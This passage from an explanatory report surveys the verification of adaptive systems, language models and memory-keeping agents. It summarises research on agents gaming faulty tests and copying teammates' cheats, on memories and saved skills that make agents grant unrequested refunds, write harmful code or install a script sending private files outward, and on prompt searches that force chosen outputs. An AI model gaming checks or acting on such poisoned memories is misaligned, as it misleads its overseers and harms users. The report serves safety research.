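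*CUBICS* (2026) notes a related weakness of runtime monitors, which typically report only whether a system has violated a constraint and do not estimate the probability of failure. The system may also be unable to determine which conditions apply, such as whether the current weather counts as rain. It may also detect only whether a whole request succeeded, when the model needs a value for each part. *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (2026) addresses this by estimating the model's parameters from observations of the whole system.

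If the model had the wrong structure, the formula would be wrong even with perfect measurements. The retry model assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. During an outage, an attempt made moments after a failed one will probably fail too, so engineers would need to add a state for the outage.

### What each guarantee depends on

| | Graph rules | Conditional certificates | Formula with measured values |
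|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | rules and forbidden patterns | guarantees, conditions and safety arguments | model structure and formula |
| Done at runtime | nothing, if the rules match the system | the machines exchange guarantees and check evidence | the system measures, calculates and adapts |
| What it establishes | no forbidden pattern ever appears | the stated guarantees hold for this combination | the estimated probability meets the requirement now |
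| Main assumption | the start is safe and the rules cover everything that can happen | the safety arguments are right and the inputs are true | the model is right and the estimates are current |

Only the graph method proves anything about an unlimited future, and its proof assumes that nothing happens outside the rules. It covers a derailed shuttle or a fallen tree only if that event has its own rule. The certificates allow for machines that nobody has designed yet, as long as those machines use the agreed vocabulary, but every condition depends on a human judgement about safety. The runtime formula responds to changes the designers did not predict, though often only after some requests have failed.

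Engineers can combine design-time and runtime checks. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes ENTRUST, Calinescu and colleagues' method for systems that change their own configurations. ENTRUST uses evidence from both kinds of check in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system meets its requirements. The assurance case can change along with the system.

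### Adaptations proposed by a language model

If a checker can evaluate any proposed configuration, a language model could make the proposals instead of an engineer. It could read the fault reports and suggest an adaptation, which the system would carry out only if the checker accepts it. The model might suggest something useless, but it could not bring about a configuration that fails the check.

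Suppose the overloaded service above has a success rate of 0.972, and a language model suggests waiting longer between attempts. If this lowers the retry rate from 0.28 to 0.22 and leaves permanent failures at 0.02, the success rate rises to 0.76/0.78 = 0.974. The checker rejects this proposal and accepts a switch to the second service, which gives a success rate of 0.988.

This protection depends on where the numbers come from. If the language model also predicts the effect of its proposal, it could predict a retry rate of 0.18, and the checker would calculate 0.976 and accept the proposal. The calculation would be correct but based on the language model's guess. The values have to come from measurements or a separately tested model, and people have to set the requirement. The checker also tests only what the requirement covers, so a proposal to send customer data to a cheaper but insecure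 service could pass a check on success rates.

*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) applies a similar separation to AI agents that manage computing infrastructure. A proposed change needs a signed certificate that ties it to current measurements, policies and the results of several validators. The prototype can also revoke certificates, which matters because an accepted configuration can stop meeting its requirement. For example, the second service would fall below 0.975 if its permanent failures rose from 1% to 2.2% of attempts.

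The evidence behind a check can also become outdated before anything goes wrong. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a runtime threshold that engineers calibrated on earlier data. If operating conditions shift, the system may still be safe, but the data no longer justify the threshold. The paper therefore calls for assurance cases that link each safety claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that a change in conditions can weaken or invalidate the claims it affects.

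## Language models whose behaviour depends on their context

A language model can change what it does while its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. It reads a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words), called its context, and calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. If the context is "hot: cold, big: small, wet:", a capable model will probably continue with "dry". If the context is "hot: HOT, big: BIG, wet:", it will probably continue with "WET". The model can do both tasks without anyone having written a rule for either.

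This ability to pick up a task from examples in the context is called *in-context learning*. Instructions such as "answer in capitals" can have the same effect, and users can supply hundreds or thousands of examples. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) lists several proposed explanations. The model may infer which familiar task the examples come from, or its calculation may include something like a few steps of training. It may also have components that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed, or form an internal vector that represents the task. None of these explanations is an adaptation rule, which would specify in advance which contexts lead to which behaviour.

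### One function or many configurations

Let f(c, q) be the model's output when it reads a context c followed by a question q. Engineers can treat f as one fixed function, in which case a single proof over all inputs would cover everything any context can make the model do. They can also treat each context c as putting the model into a configuration, a function f_c that turns questions into answers. The model then reconfigures itself whenever its context changes.

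Both descriptions fit the same calculation, because f_c(q) is f(c, q). To check f as a whole, engineers need only a property and a method that can handle all inputs. Checking configurations would let them divide up the work, but they would also need to know which contexts produce the same configuration. In the scale car, the yaw-rate component's rules make it easy to see which eight states share the configuration Measured. If every context that asks for a French translation put a language model into one "translating" configuration, a single check of that configuration would cover them all. But two requests with nearly the same wording may lead to different behaviour, and the only general test of whether two contexts are equivalent is to compare the answers to every question.

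The context also grows with each message and reply in a conversation, so the model's own output helps determine its next configuration, much as one component's adaptation can trigger another's.

### Counting the contexts

With 100,000 possible tokens in each of 1,000 positions, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ contexts. A thousand tokens is only a page or two of text, and many models accept far more. Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) observed in *Taming AI Bots* that most possible sentences are gibberish, and so are most of these contexts. A check over all contexts still has to include the gibberish, because an attacker can type it.

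Some applications avoid the problem by restricting the input. If customers can only choose from three menus with ten options each, there are 1,000 contexts. Developers can run the model on all of them with random sampling switched off and read every answer. But a free-text box that holds ten tokens allows 10⁵⁰ contexts, which is too many to run.

However, symbolic methods can handle enormous sets if the sets have a simple structure, so size alone is not the obstacle. Seventeen yes-or-no variables can encode any token from a vocabulary of 100,000, so a context of 1,000 tokens needs 17,000 variables. In a decision diagram, the condition "token number 5 appears nowhere" requires one chain of 17 nodes for each position. A diagram with about 17,000 nodes can therefore represent every context that meets this condition, which is 99% of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contexts.

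Engineers lack a stated rule linking contexts to behaviour, such as "if the context asks for a password, the model refuses". The weights are in one sense a complete rule, since they determine the probability of every output. But that rule consists of billions of multiplications and additions, and decision diagrams are poorly suited to multiplication.

Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, show what becomes possible once there are explicit rules. They work with C-RASP, a small programming language designed to express what *transformers* can compute. The transformer is the design behind most current language models. One C-RASP program decides whether a text of square brackets is properly nested:

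1. Count the opening brackets so far.
2. Count the closing brackets so far.
3. Record a violation wherever there are more closing than opening brackets.
4. At the end, accept the text if there was no violation and the two counts are equal.

The text "][" has equal counts at the end, but the program rejects it because of the violation at the first bracket.

Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control software, so that an existing model checker can verify them for texts of every length. In one application, they search for a smaller program that accepts the same texts as a given one. Whenever the checker finds a text that only one of the two programs accepts, the search adds it to its examples and tries again. Checking took a total of 10 to 91 seconds in each successful search. For several languages, the tool found no correct program within its 300-second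 limit.

These programs have only a few rules and recognise simple patterns. Jiang and colleagues wrote them by hand or learned them from examples, rather than extracting them from trained language models. According to their paper, existing translations from transformers to C-RASP work only for an idealised class of transformers. The results show that a check can be possible even with infinitely many inputs, but they don't provide the missing rules for a real model.

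### What no program can always decide

Without such rules, a checker has to work from the weights. Its basic task is to determine whether any input leads to a given output, and many safety properties reduce to this question. For example, to verify that a spam filter rejects every message with a malicious keyword, the checker searches for a message with such a keyword that the filter accepts.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies this question for *transformer encoders*, which read a whole text and return a result such as "accept". Their layers use *attention*, which scores the positions in the text and combines information from them according to those scores. For one class of encoders the question is *undecidable*: no program can answer it correctly for every encoder in the class. The proof assumes that texts can have any length and that attention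 uses only the positions with the highest score. It also assumes that the encoder receives detailed information about each position, including the sum 0 + 1 + … + i at position i. The question remains undecidable even if the number of bits used in the calculation grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

A similar proof by Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, is easier to follow. A *state-space model* is an alternative to a transformer that keeps a running summary h of the text so far. When it reads the token x, it updates the summary by a rule of the form

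new h = gate(x) · old h + increment(x)

Now take a simple machine with two counters. At each step it can add one to a counter, subtract one, or test whether a counter is zero. Such machines can in principle carry out any computation, and no program can decide for all of them whether they ever reach their final state. The proof turns any such machine into a state-space model:

1. Write a run of the machine as a text, with one token for each step.
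2. Build a model whose summary contains the two counters, so that a token for "add one to counter 1" increases the first number by one.
3. Make the model reject the text if any step breaks the machine's rules, such as a successful test for zero when the counter is at 2.
4. Make it accept the text only if the last step reaches the final state.

The model accepts some text if and only if the machine can reach its final state. No program can always decide whether the machine can reach that state, so no program can always decide whether the model accepts some text.

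The counters in this proof can grow without limit, but real computers usually store each number in a fixed number of bits, so the summary has finitely many possible values. For a one-layer model whose summary is ten eight-bit numbers, there are 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴. If the model accepts a text so long that the summary takes the same value twice, it will also accept the text with the part between those two points removed. A model that accepts at least one text therefore accepts one below a certain length. The checker can in principle compute all reachable values of the summary in rounds, as it does for the lighting system.

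Sälzer and colleagues prove that fixed-width arithmetic makes the question decidable for transformer encoders too. Limiting the length of the text also makes it decidable, since a program can then try every text. But a decidable question can still take an impractical amount of time or memory to answer.

### Short descriptions of very long inputs

A compact transformer may accept nothing except extremely long texts. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, proved this for *unique-hard-attention transformers*, in which each attention step takes information from just one position, the one with the highest score. They begin with texts that contain a counter:

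0000a₁#0001a₂#0010a₃# … #1111a₁₆#

A transformer can check that each four-digit binary number is one more than the number before it, and that neighbouring letters a₁, a₂ and so on form permitted pairs. The shortest text it accepts has 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols in all. With 40 binary digits instead of four, the transformer only has to be modestly larger, but the shortest text it accepts has 2⁴⁰ blocks, about a trillion.

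Bergsträßer and colleagues then arrange many such sequences as the rows of a grid and have the transformer compare each row with the one before. The resulting transformers grow only polynomially in size with a number n, but the shortest text they accept has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols, which is more than 10³⁰⁸ for n = 10. Testing such a model on texts of practical length would wrongly suggest that it accepts nothing.

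They conclude that checking whether a transformer of this type accepts any text is *EXPSPACE-complete*, so in the worst case a general method needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the model. Checking whether two such transformers accept the same texts is equally hard. A program can convert any of these transformers into a temporal logic formula that existing tools can analyse, but the formula may be exponentially larger than the transformer.

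The table gives the main results on deciding whether any text leads to a given output. *NP-complete* means that a program can quickly confirm an example once someone has found it, but nobody knows a method that finds one in polynomial time in every case. *PSPACE-complete* problems need only a polynomial amount of memory, but are at least as hard as NP-complete ones. No method can solve every case of a *NEXPTIME-hard* problem in polynomial time.

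| Model | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer encoder (Sälzer and colleagues) | any length, precision unlimited or growing slowly with length | undecidable |
| Transformer encoder | length at most n | NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete |
| Transformer encoder | any length, fixed-width arithmetic | decidable but NEXPTIME-hard |
| Unique-hard-attention transformer (Bergsträßer and colleagues) | any length | EXPSPACE-complete |
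| State-space model (Alsmann and Lange) | any length, precision unlimited or growing slowly with length | undecidable |
| State-space model, diagonal type | any length, constant number of bits | PSPACE-complete |

The second row has two results because the size of the problem can be measured in two ways. A length limit of 1,000 takes four digits to write but allows texts of 1,000 tokens. The problem is NP-complete if the full 1,000 counts towards its size, and NEXPTIME-complete if only the digits do. For the fixed-width encoders in the third row, the lower bound assumes that encoders can use any information about position. If that information repeats periodically, as it commonly does in practice, Sälzer and colleagues prove only that the problem is no harder than NEXPTIME.

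Even small models can be hard to verify. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) considers transformers with finite arithmetic, two attention layers and a single attention calculation in each. Deciding whether such a model never produces a given output is *co-NP-complete*. Anyone can confirm that the model produces the output by running it on a text that causes it, but nobody knows an equally quick way to confirm in every case that no such text exists. The same paper finds designs that are easier to check. In one, every attention layer except the last can use only a short stretch of text, and under further conditions a program can decide the question in polynomial time.

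### Why hardness does not settle the case of one model

All these theorems concern methods that must work for every model in a class, so a particular model may still be easy to check. For example, if developers remove a token from the list of possible outputs, a one-line proof shows that the model never produces it in any of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ contexts.

The models in the hardness proofs are also unusual, since researchers built them to verify the steps of a machine or the digits of an enormous counter. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that transformers unable to encode such counters may be easier to verify, and that the evidence is mixed on whether training can produce compact transformers that do encode them. A text of 10³⁰⁸ symbols does not fit into any real context either. With a realistic limit on length, the result for bounded texts applies, and verification is still hard in the worst case but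 much less so.

Experience with simpler neural networks supports this reply. Jiang and colleagues note that verification is NP-complete for networks with a fixed number of inputs, yet researchers hold a yearly competition for verification tools. Bergsträßer and colleagues report substantial practical progress in verifying such networks, but say that transformers remain largely out of reach.

Sälzer and colleagues also stress that undecidability does not rule out incomplete methods, which may end without a verdict. One such method replaces each number in the calculation with a range that covers its value in every context. Suppose the model produces an unwanted token only if its score exceeds 5. If the computed range for the score is −3 to 4, the token is impossible. If the range is −3 to 9, the check is inconclusive, because the true maximum may still be below 5. These ranges over-approximate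 the possible values and tend to widen from layer to layer, so the check is more likely to be inconclusive for a large model.

A proof also needs an exact definition of the unwanted output, and "dangerous medical advice" is not exact in the way a single token is. Developers could have a second model classify the answers, but the proof would then be about the classifier's labels, which may be wrong.

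### Searching for a prompt that works

Researchers have therefore also studied reachability by experiment. The *reachable output set* of a model contains every output that some prompt can produce from a given starting context. With x₀ for the starting context and u for the prompt that someone adds, it is

R(x₀) = {y : some u leads from x₀ to the output y}

Soatto and colleagues analysed such sets mathematically in 2023. They grouped sentences by meaning and argued that a well-trained model can reach any meaning, though with small probability. They concluded that a skilled adversary could steer a chatbot into any state, but that designers could add safeguards to keep it out of undesirable ones.

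Later that year, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, measured part of the reachable set for models that are now old and small. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia, chose a target token, and searched for a prompt of up to ten tokens that, when placed before the passage, would make the target the most likely continuation. The search tried short prompts first and then used the model's gradients to find promising replacements for individual tokens.

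The search succeeded over 97% of the time when the target was the token that actually came next in the article, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the 75 tokens to which the model had assigned the highest probabilities. For targets drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary, it succeeded 46% of the time with Falcon-7b. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

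If a search finds a prompt that produces the target output, anyone can run the prompt again to confirm that the output is reachable. A failed search does not prove that the output is unreachable. Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows about 10⁴⁸ prompts of ten tokens, and the search tried only a tiny fraction of them, so other prompts may reach many of the 54% of targets that it missed.

Bhargava and colleagues also derived a condition under which a single attention layer cannot reach an output. The condition compares how far the starting text pulls the layer's output away from the target with how strongly k added tokens can pull it back. The added tokens' pull has an upper limit proportional to k. If the starting text's pull exceeds that limit, no prompt of k tokens can produce the target. But this result is about one layer's internal vectors, and a full model has many layers with other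 calculations between them.

### How much a sample can establish

If developers cannot search all prompts, they can draw some at random and state precisely what the sample supports. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, provide a method and a software toolkit for this, which Apple released in January 2026. The developers first choose a distribution of prompts and sort the possible outputs into N classes, such as "safe" and "unsafe". They also choose a threshold p, and the method looks for every class with a probability of at least p. The number of samples follows in four steps:

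1. One random prompt misses a particular class of this kind with probability at most 1 − p.
2. If the samples are independent, m of them all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ.
3. The probability that they miss at least one of up to N such classes is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ.
4. To keep this below an allowed error δ, the developers need m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p).

The theorem also requires at least as many samples as classes. It makes no assumption about how the model works, so the same numbers apply to any model.

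With two classes and an allowed error of 5%, the requirements are:

| Smallest probability to detect | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 368 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 36,900 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.7 million |

If 368 samples contain no unsafe output, the developers can conclude, with a 5% risk of error, that unsafe outputs have a probability below 1%, but not that they are unreachable. Even after 36,900 clean samples, the rate might be just under 1 in 10,000, so a service with a million conversations a day could still produce almost 100 unsafe answers in that time.

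The guarantee also applies only to the distribution the prompts were drawn from. Suppose a phrase makes the model unsafe and appears in one in a billion ordinary prompts. A sample of 36,900 prompts would have about a 0.004% chance of including it. But an attacker could use the phrase every time, after searching for one as Bhargava and colleagues did if they didn't already know it. Cheng and colleagues state that the guarantees do not transfer to a different distribution of prompts, set of starting contexts or way of measuring the output.

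When outputs are sorted into classes, sampling errs in the opposite direction from an over-approximation. Every sampled class is reachable, but the sample may miss some reachable classes. Sampling can therefore prove that a fault exists, but a proof of safety needs a set that includes every reachable class.

### Examples that enlarge the reachable set

Cheng and colleagues used their method to test how far users can control a model. They call a set of outputs *controllable* if users can reach each one from every starting context, though their experiments required only 90% of starting contexts. In the main test, a user asks for a text with a given level of formality from 0 to 1. A separate model scores the result, and the user reports the error and asks again, for up to five turns. They tested three small open models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B.

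Without examples, none of the three models could reach the full range of formality within five turns. With five examples in the first message, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B could not. The weights were the same in both cases, so the examples alone enlarged the controllable set. One turn with examples gave Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B wider coverage than five turns of feedback without them, but feedback helped SmolLM3-3B more.

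The transcripts suggest that Qwen3-4B tended to pick the example closest to the requested formality and change a few words. When the user asked for 25.65%, it adapted "Wow I'm so tired", which the prompt had labelled as 25% formal. Its first attempt scored 12.27% and its second 25.24%. But when the user asked for 96.31%, it produced five texts that all scored above 99%, despite feedback each time that the text was too formal.

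Success on one task did not predict success on another. Gemma3-4B covered the full range of formality but not both possibilities when the user asked for an even or an odd number. When users requested a certain average word length, the controllable share of the range was 61% for Gemma3-4B, 18% for SmolLM3-3B and 7% for Qwen3-4B. Larger versions of Qwen, with up to 14 billion parameters, were more controllable than smaller ones, so these percentages may not apply to today's leading models, which are much larger.

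The researchers also tested their bound on Gemma3-4B. They used 10,000 responses as a stand-in for the true distribution and ran the method 200 times. The formula required 104 samples, but about 40 were enough to achieve the promised reliability, so the bound overestimated the number needed by a factor of about 2.5 in this case.

A larger controllable set helps users who want a certain style, but it can also include unwanted outputs. A developer who measures the set has to decide for each class of output whether users should be able to reach it.

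### When examples change more than the task

The formality examples changed how the model did the task they illustrated, but examples can also affect answers to unrelated questions. Researchers first described *emergent misalignment* in models after fine-tuning, which changes the weights. Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour led to bad answers on other subjects. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* tests whether context alone can have the same effect, with a narrow harmful behaviour in the context spreading to unrelated, harmless questions.

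Suppose a context contains ten pieces of dangerous medical advice, followed by a question about how to spend a rainy afternoon. The advice could appear in several forms:

- as examples of questions and answers for the model to continue
- as a document for it to assess
- as its own earlier replies
- as the output of an external tool

The harmful sentences are the same in each case, but as examples they set a pattern to follow, while in a document they are statements that may be true or false. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* finds that the spread of harmful behaviour depends both on the content and on whether the context presents it as something to continue. In earlier work that the paper discusses, instructions to prioritise the context strengthened the effect, which the researchers attributed to a conflict between safety and following the context.

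To judge the answers, the experimenters used both a separate model and human raters who did not know which version of the context had produced each answer. The experimenters did not treat agreement between models as proof that a judgement was right, because different models can make the same errors.

An engineer could read such experiments as attempts to discover a language model's adaptation rules. The guard "the context contains harmful advice" is too crude, because a filter based on it would block a request to criticise a bad article just as it would block a list of bad examples to imitate. A better guard would refer to how the context presents the advice. Experiments can support such a rule only for the models and contexts they cover, whereas the guards in the scale car hold by design.

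Ordinary users rarely write ten harmful examples and then ask about something else, so a random sample of ordinary prompts may contain no such case. Developers could therefore sample each of the four forms above separately. With 368 samples per form, or 1,472 in total, they could detect an unsafe rate of 1% in any form, with a 5% risk of error for each. They would still miss any form they had not thought of. A context of this kind normally affects only its own conversation, unless the system stores part of it and reads it back later.

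## Agents that store memories and write their own tools

An *agent* is a language model that reads a description of the situation, chooses an action such as running a command, receives the result and chooses again. If its choices depend only on the current situation, engineers can sometimes check every decision it could make.

### A complete check of an agent without memory

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, built a tool for this. One of their tasks is a 4 × 4 grid of ice with four holes, which the agent has to cross from one corner to the opposite one. About one move in three goes where the agent intended, and the others slip to one side. The tool builds a model of the agent on the ice:

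1. Write the starting position into a prompt that also explains the rules.
2. Run the language model on the prompt and convert its answer, such as "DOWN", into an action.
3. Add every position that this action can lead to, with its probability.
4. Do the same for each new position until no more appear.
5. Give the finished Markov chain to a model checker, which calculates the exact probability that the agent ever falls into a hole.

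The first four steps compute a reachable set in rounds, as for the lighting system, but use the language model's answers instead of written adaptation rules. The tool runs the model without analysing its weights, so the hardness results for transformers are not an obstacle.

Gross and colleagues tested five small open models. Four fell in with a probability of 96% to 98%, compared with 18% for a controller trained on the task by trial and error. The fifth, Mistral 7B, never fell in, but it also never reached the far corner, which is six moves from the start, because it could reach only four positions. The figures fit a model that always answers "UP" and slides back and forth along the top edge. Also checking that the agent could still reach the corner would have revealed this failure.

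The largest check that finished, on a simplified stock market, covered 691 states in 11 minutes and found a 15% chance of bankruptcy for Llama 3.2. Running the language models took most of the time. DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, which reasons at length before it answers, took over four hours for the 17 states of the ice task and did not finish the stock market check within five hours.

The method assumes that the same prompt always gets the same answer, which the researchers ensured by fixing the random seed. It also assumes that the prompt contains only the current state. If the prompt also listed all the agent's earlier positions, the model might output a different move each time the agent returned to the same spot, so the checker would have to treat every history as a separate state. With up to three outcomes per move, there are up to 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) histories of 20 moves. At six answers a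 second, roughly the speed of the Gemma 3n check, covering them would take 18 years. The computation would also never stop by itself, because every round would produce new, longer histories.

Engineers can merge histories if the differences between them do not matter. *Stateful CARS* (2026) gives a condition under which many histories can share one abstract state, containing things like permissions, relevant database facts and the remaining budget. Engineers can use this state to determine which actions are still allowed, because that doesn't depend on the probabilities the model assigns. They can't use it to predict which allowed action the model will take, since two histories with the same permissions and budget may lead to different choices.

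### Memory as state

*Agent memory* consists of records that an agent stores and later reads back into its context. Suppose a customer-service agent grants a refund, receives a high rating and stores the lesson "refunds lead to high ratings". Weeks later another customer asks a simple question, the system retrieves the lesson, and the agent offers a refund the customer didn't request. The stored lesson has changed the agent's configuration without changing its weights.

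With m for the contents of the memory, the agent handles a task x in three steps:

- retrieve: r = the records in m that seem relevant to x
- act: y = what the model does when its context contains x and r
- update: m′ = U(m, x, y, feedback)

This is a transition system whose state is m. Some agents also write programs for their own use, save procedures called *skills*, or revise their own instructions. These files are also part of m.

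Such a system lacks two of the three things that exhaustive checking requires: a stated set of alternatives and stated rules. It has no stated set of alternatives because a record can contain any text. Engineers could supply one by restricting the agent to 100 approved lessons, each either present or absent. This would give 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible memories, and a decision diagram can store sets of that size. The rules would still be missing, because a language model often writes the update and nobody has a rule for how a given lesson will alter the agent's later choices.

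Only some properties meet the third requirement, that the property be stated in the model's variables. "No refund without an approved claim" is easy to state this way, but "the agent acts in the customer's interest" is not. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, describes one way to check the first kind, which is to assume the language model could give any answer and check what follows. If the surrounding software blocks unapproved refunds, the property holds whatever is in memory. Otherwise, the check reports a violation even if the agent would never issue one.

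### How agents changed when memories accumulated

These agents have no rules to analyse, so researchers have let them update themselves and measured the results. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) introduced the term *misevolution* for harmful changes caused by an agent's own updates. They tested four things an agent can change: its memory, its workflow (how it combines several calls to a model), its tools and its weights.

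In the memory experiment, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on ordinary programming tasks for three rounds and stored strategies from them. In the workflow experiment, an optimiser spent 20 rounds improving how an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B solved coding problems. The researchers then asked both agents for harmful code. They also tried adding a short reminder, telling the first agent to treat its memories only as references and the second to pay attention to safety when combining answers.

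| Agent | Refused | Produced harmful code |
|---|---|---|
| Memory: before | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Memory: after three rounds | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| Memory: after, with reminder | 66.9% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: before | 36.3% | 54.4% |
| Workflow: after optimisation | 5.6% | 83.1% |
| Workflow: after, with reminder | 13.1% | 77.5% |

The optimised workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers and tended to select the most detailed one. For a harmful request, that could be the most dangerous answer.

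In the tool experiments, the agent first wrote a tool for a harmless task, such as unpacking archives. It then received a second task designed to expose any weakness, such as unpacking an archive built to overwrite a system file. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Sometimes the tool was flawed, and sometimes a sound tool needed a safety check that the agent left out. Agents also rarely noticed malicious code hidden in public software. The best of six models refused to turn such code into a tool in 7.3% of cases, or 69% when the prompt asked it to assess safety. The models that retrained their own weights also became less safe, but gradually.

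In another test, researchers gave seven leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a memory of earlier cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The models often repeated whatever had earned good feedback, even when this was bad for the people they were serving. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breaths. The average rate of unsafe answers was 71.8% with the memory and zero without it. The researchers hand-wrote the 40 histories used as memories, so the test shows that such memories can lead to unsafe answers but doesn't measure how often agents acquire them.

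Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B to see how an agent's memory develops, and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its safety was stable through round 50 and collapsed at round 60. In the logs between those rounds, the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. This was one simulation with ten test questions at each checkpoint, so the timing is weak evidence about other agents. But it shows that an agent can pass five tests in a row and fail the sixth with no change to its weights or instructions. As on the 777, a stored event determined how the system would respond to a later one.

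### Later evidence, and a different time course

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether harmless experience alone makes agents less safe. They let agents built on seven models learn from harmless tasks on websites and in a simulated household, then gave them harmful instructions. All seven models carried out more of the harmful instructions than before on all three benchmarks, with increases of 1.8 to 14 percentage points. On one web benchmark, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

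Longer prompts might have caused this, so the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. In this test, GPT-4o's rate was 37% before learning, 51% with memories and 38% with the extra instructions. The content of the memories was therefore responsible, and Zhao and colleagues explain that nearly all of it describes how to complete tasks, which makes an agent more likely to act when it should refuse. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then refused harmless requests too.

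The time course differs from the sudden collapse in the customer-service simulation. Here the rate of harmful actions rose sharply at the start and then stayed high, and safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps. The two results may well have different causes, because a general inclination to act can build up from the first few memories, while a mistaken belief about refunds forms only after a particular event. Developers who test only for an early rise in harmful actions could stop before a sudden collapse occurs.

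*MemEvoBench* (2026) supports the role of memory from the other direction: when its experimenters removed an agent's accumulated memory, attacks succeeded much less often.

Saved skills can also carry harm into a new session. In an example from *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to install a script that sends private settings files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard setup. In a later session, someone asks only for the standard setup, and the agent installs the same script. The researchers ran 21 combinations of agents and learning methods, all on one language model, through alternating malicious and harmless tasks. They then cleared everything except the saved skills and set three harmless tasks. All 21 combinations had saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. Half of the learning tasks were malicious, so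 these figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary use has the same effect.

### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

When several agents read the same records, one agent's output becomes part of another's state. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed that test. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

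Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared file that showed their teammates' code and labelled it accepted or rejected, depending on whether it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, but one compared three models:

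| Model | No accepted cheat in the file | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test.

The first column is high for gpt-5.6-luna because the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty file and no such sentence. The share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68% when a note in the file also said that auditors had later overturned the acceptance.

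Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12%. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid controlled only the planted agents, so this comparison is weaker evidence of causation than the experiments that changed a single label.

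The spread resembles a chain reaction between embedded components. In the lighting system, the next component adapts to the quality label sent with the data, and the label "accepted" has a similar effect here. Testing each part alone misses the problem in both cases.

But the light control's adaptation rules use only the label, while an agent also reads the code. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. Labeling an output as bad would stop a well-designed component from using it, but an agent can still copy the working method from the code.

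Components also follow the same rule every time, whereas 94% and 4% are measured frequencies. Engineers could put them into a Markov chain. Suppose that each agent in a long line sees only the work of the agent before it, and let p be the long-run share of cheaters:

p = 0.94p + 0.04(1 − p), so p = 0.04/0.10 = 0.4

Cheating would settle at 40%, ten times the rate among agents who see honest work. This assumes that the two frequencies stay the same, but they do not reliably carry over to other problems. On the networks' second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Among agents who continued in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so the notes passed on little of the effect.

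### Checking a record before storing it

Developers can control what enters an agent's memory even if nobody can calculate what that memory will do. The simplest checks concern the form of a change. *Verifiable Memory* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows only seven operations, such as adding, revising or retrieving an entry, and a command that breaks the rules leaves the memory unchanged. Models also judge whether a change is relevant and supported by evidence, but only during training. *TOKI* (2026) uses a fixed rule to resolve a conflict between a new fact and one existing fact, and reports an error if there are several existing facts to choose from.

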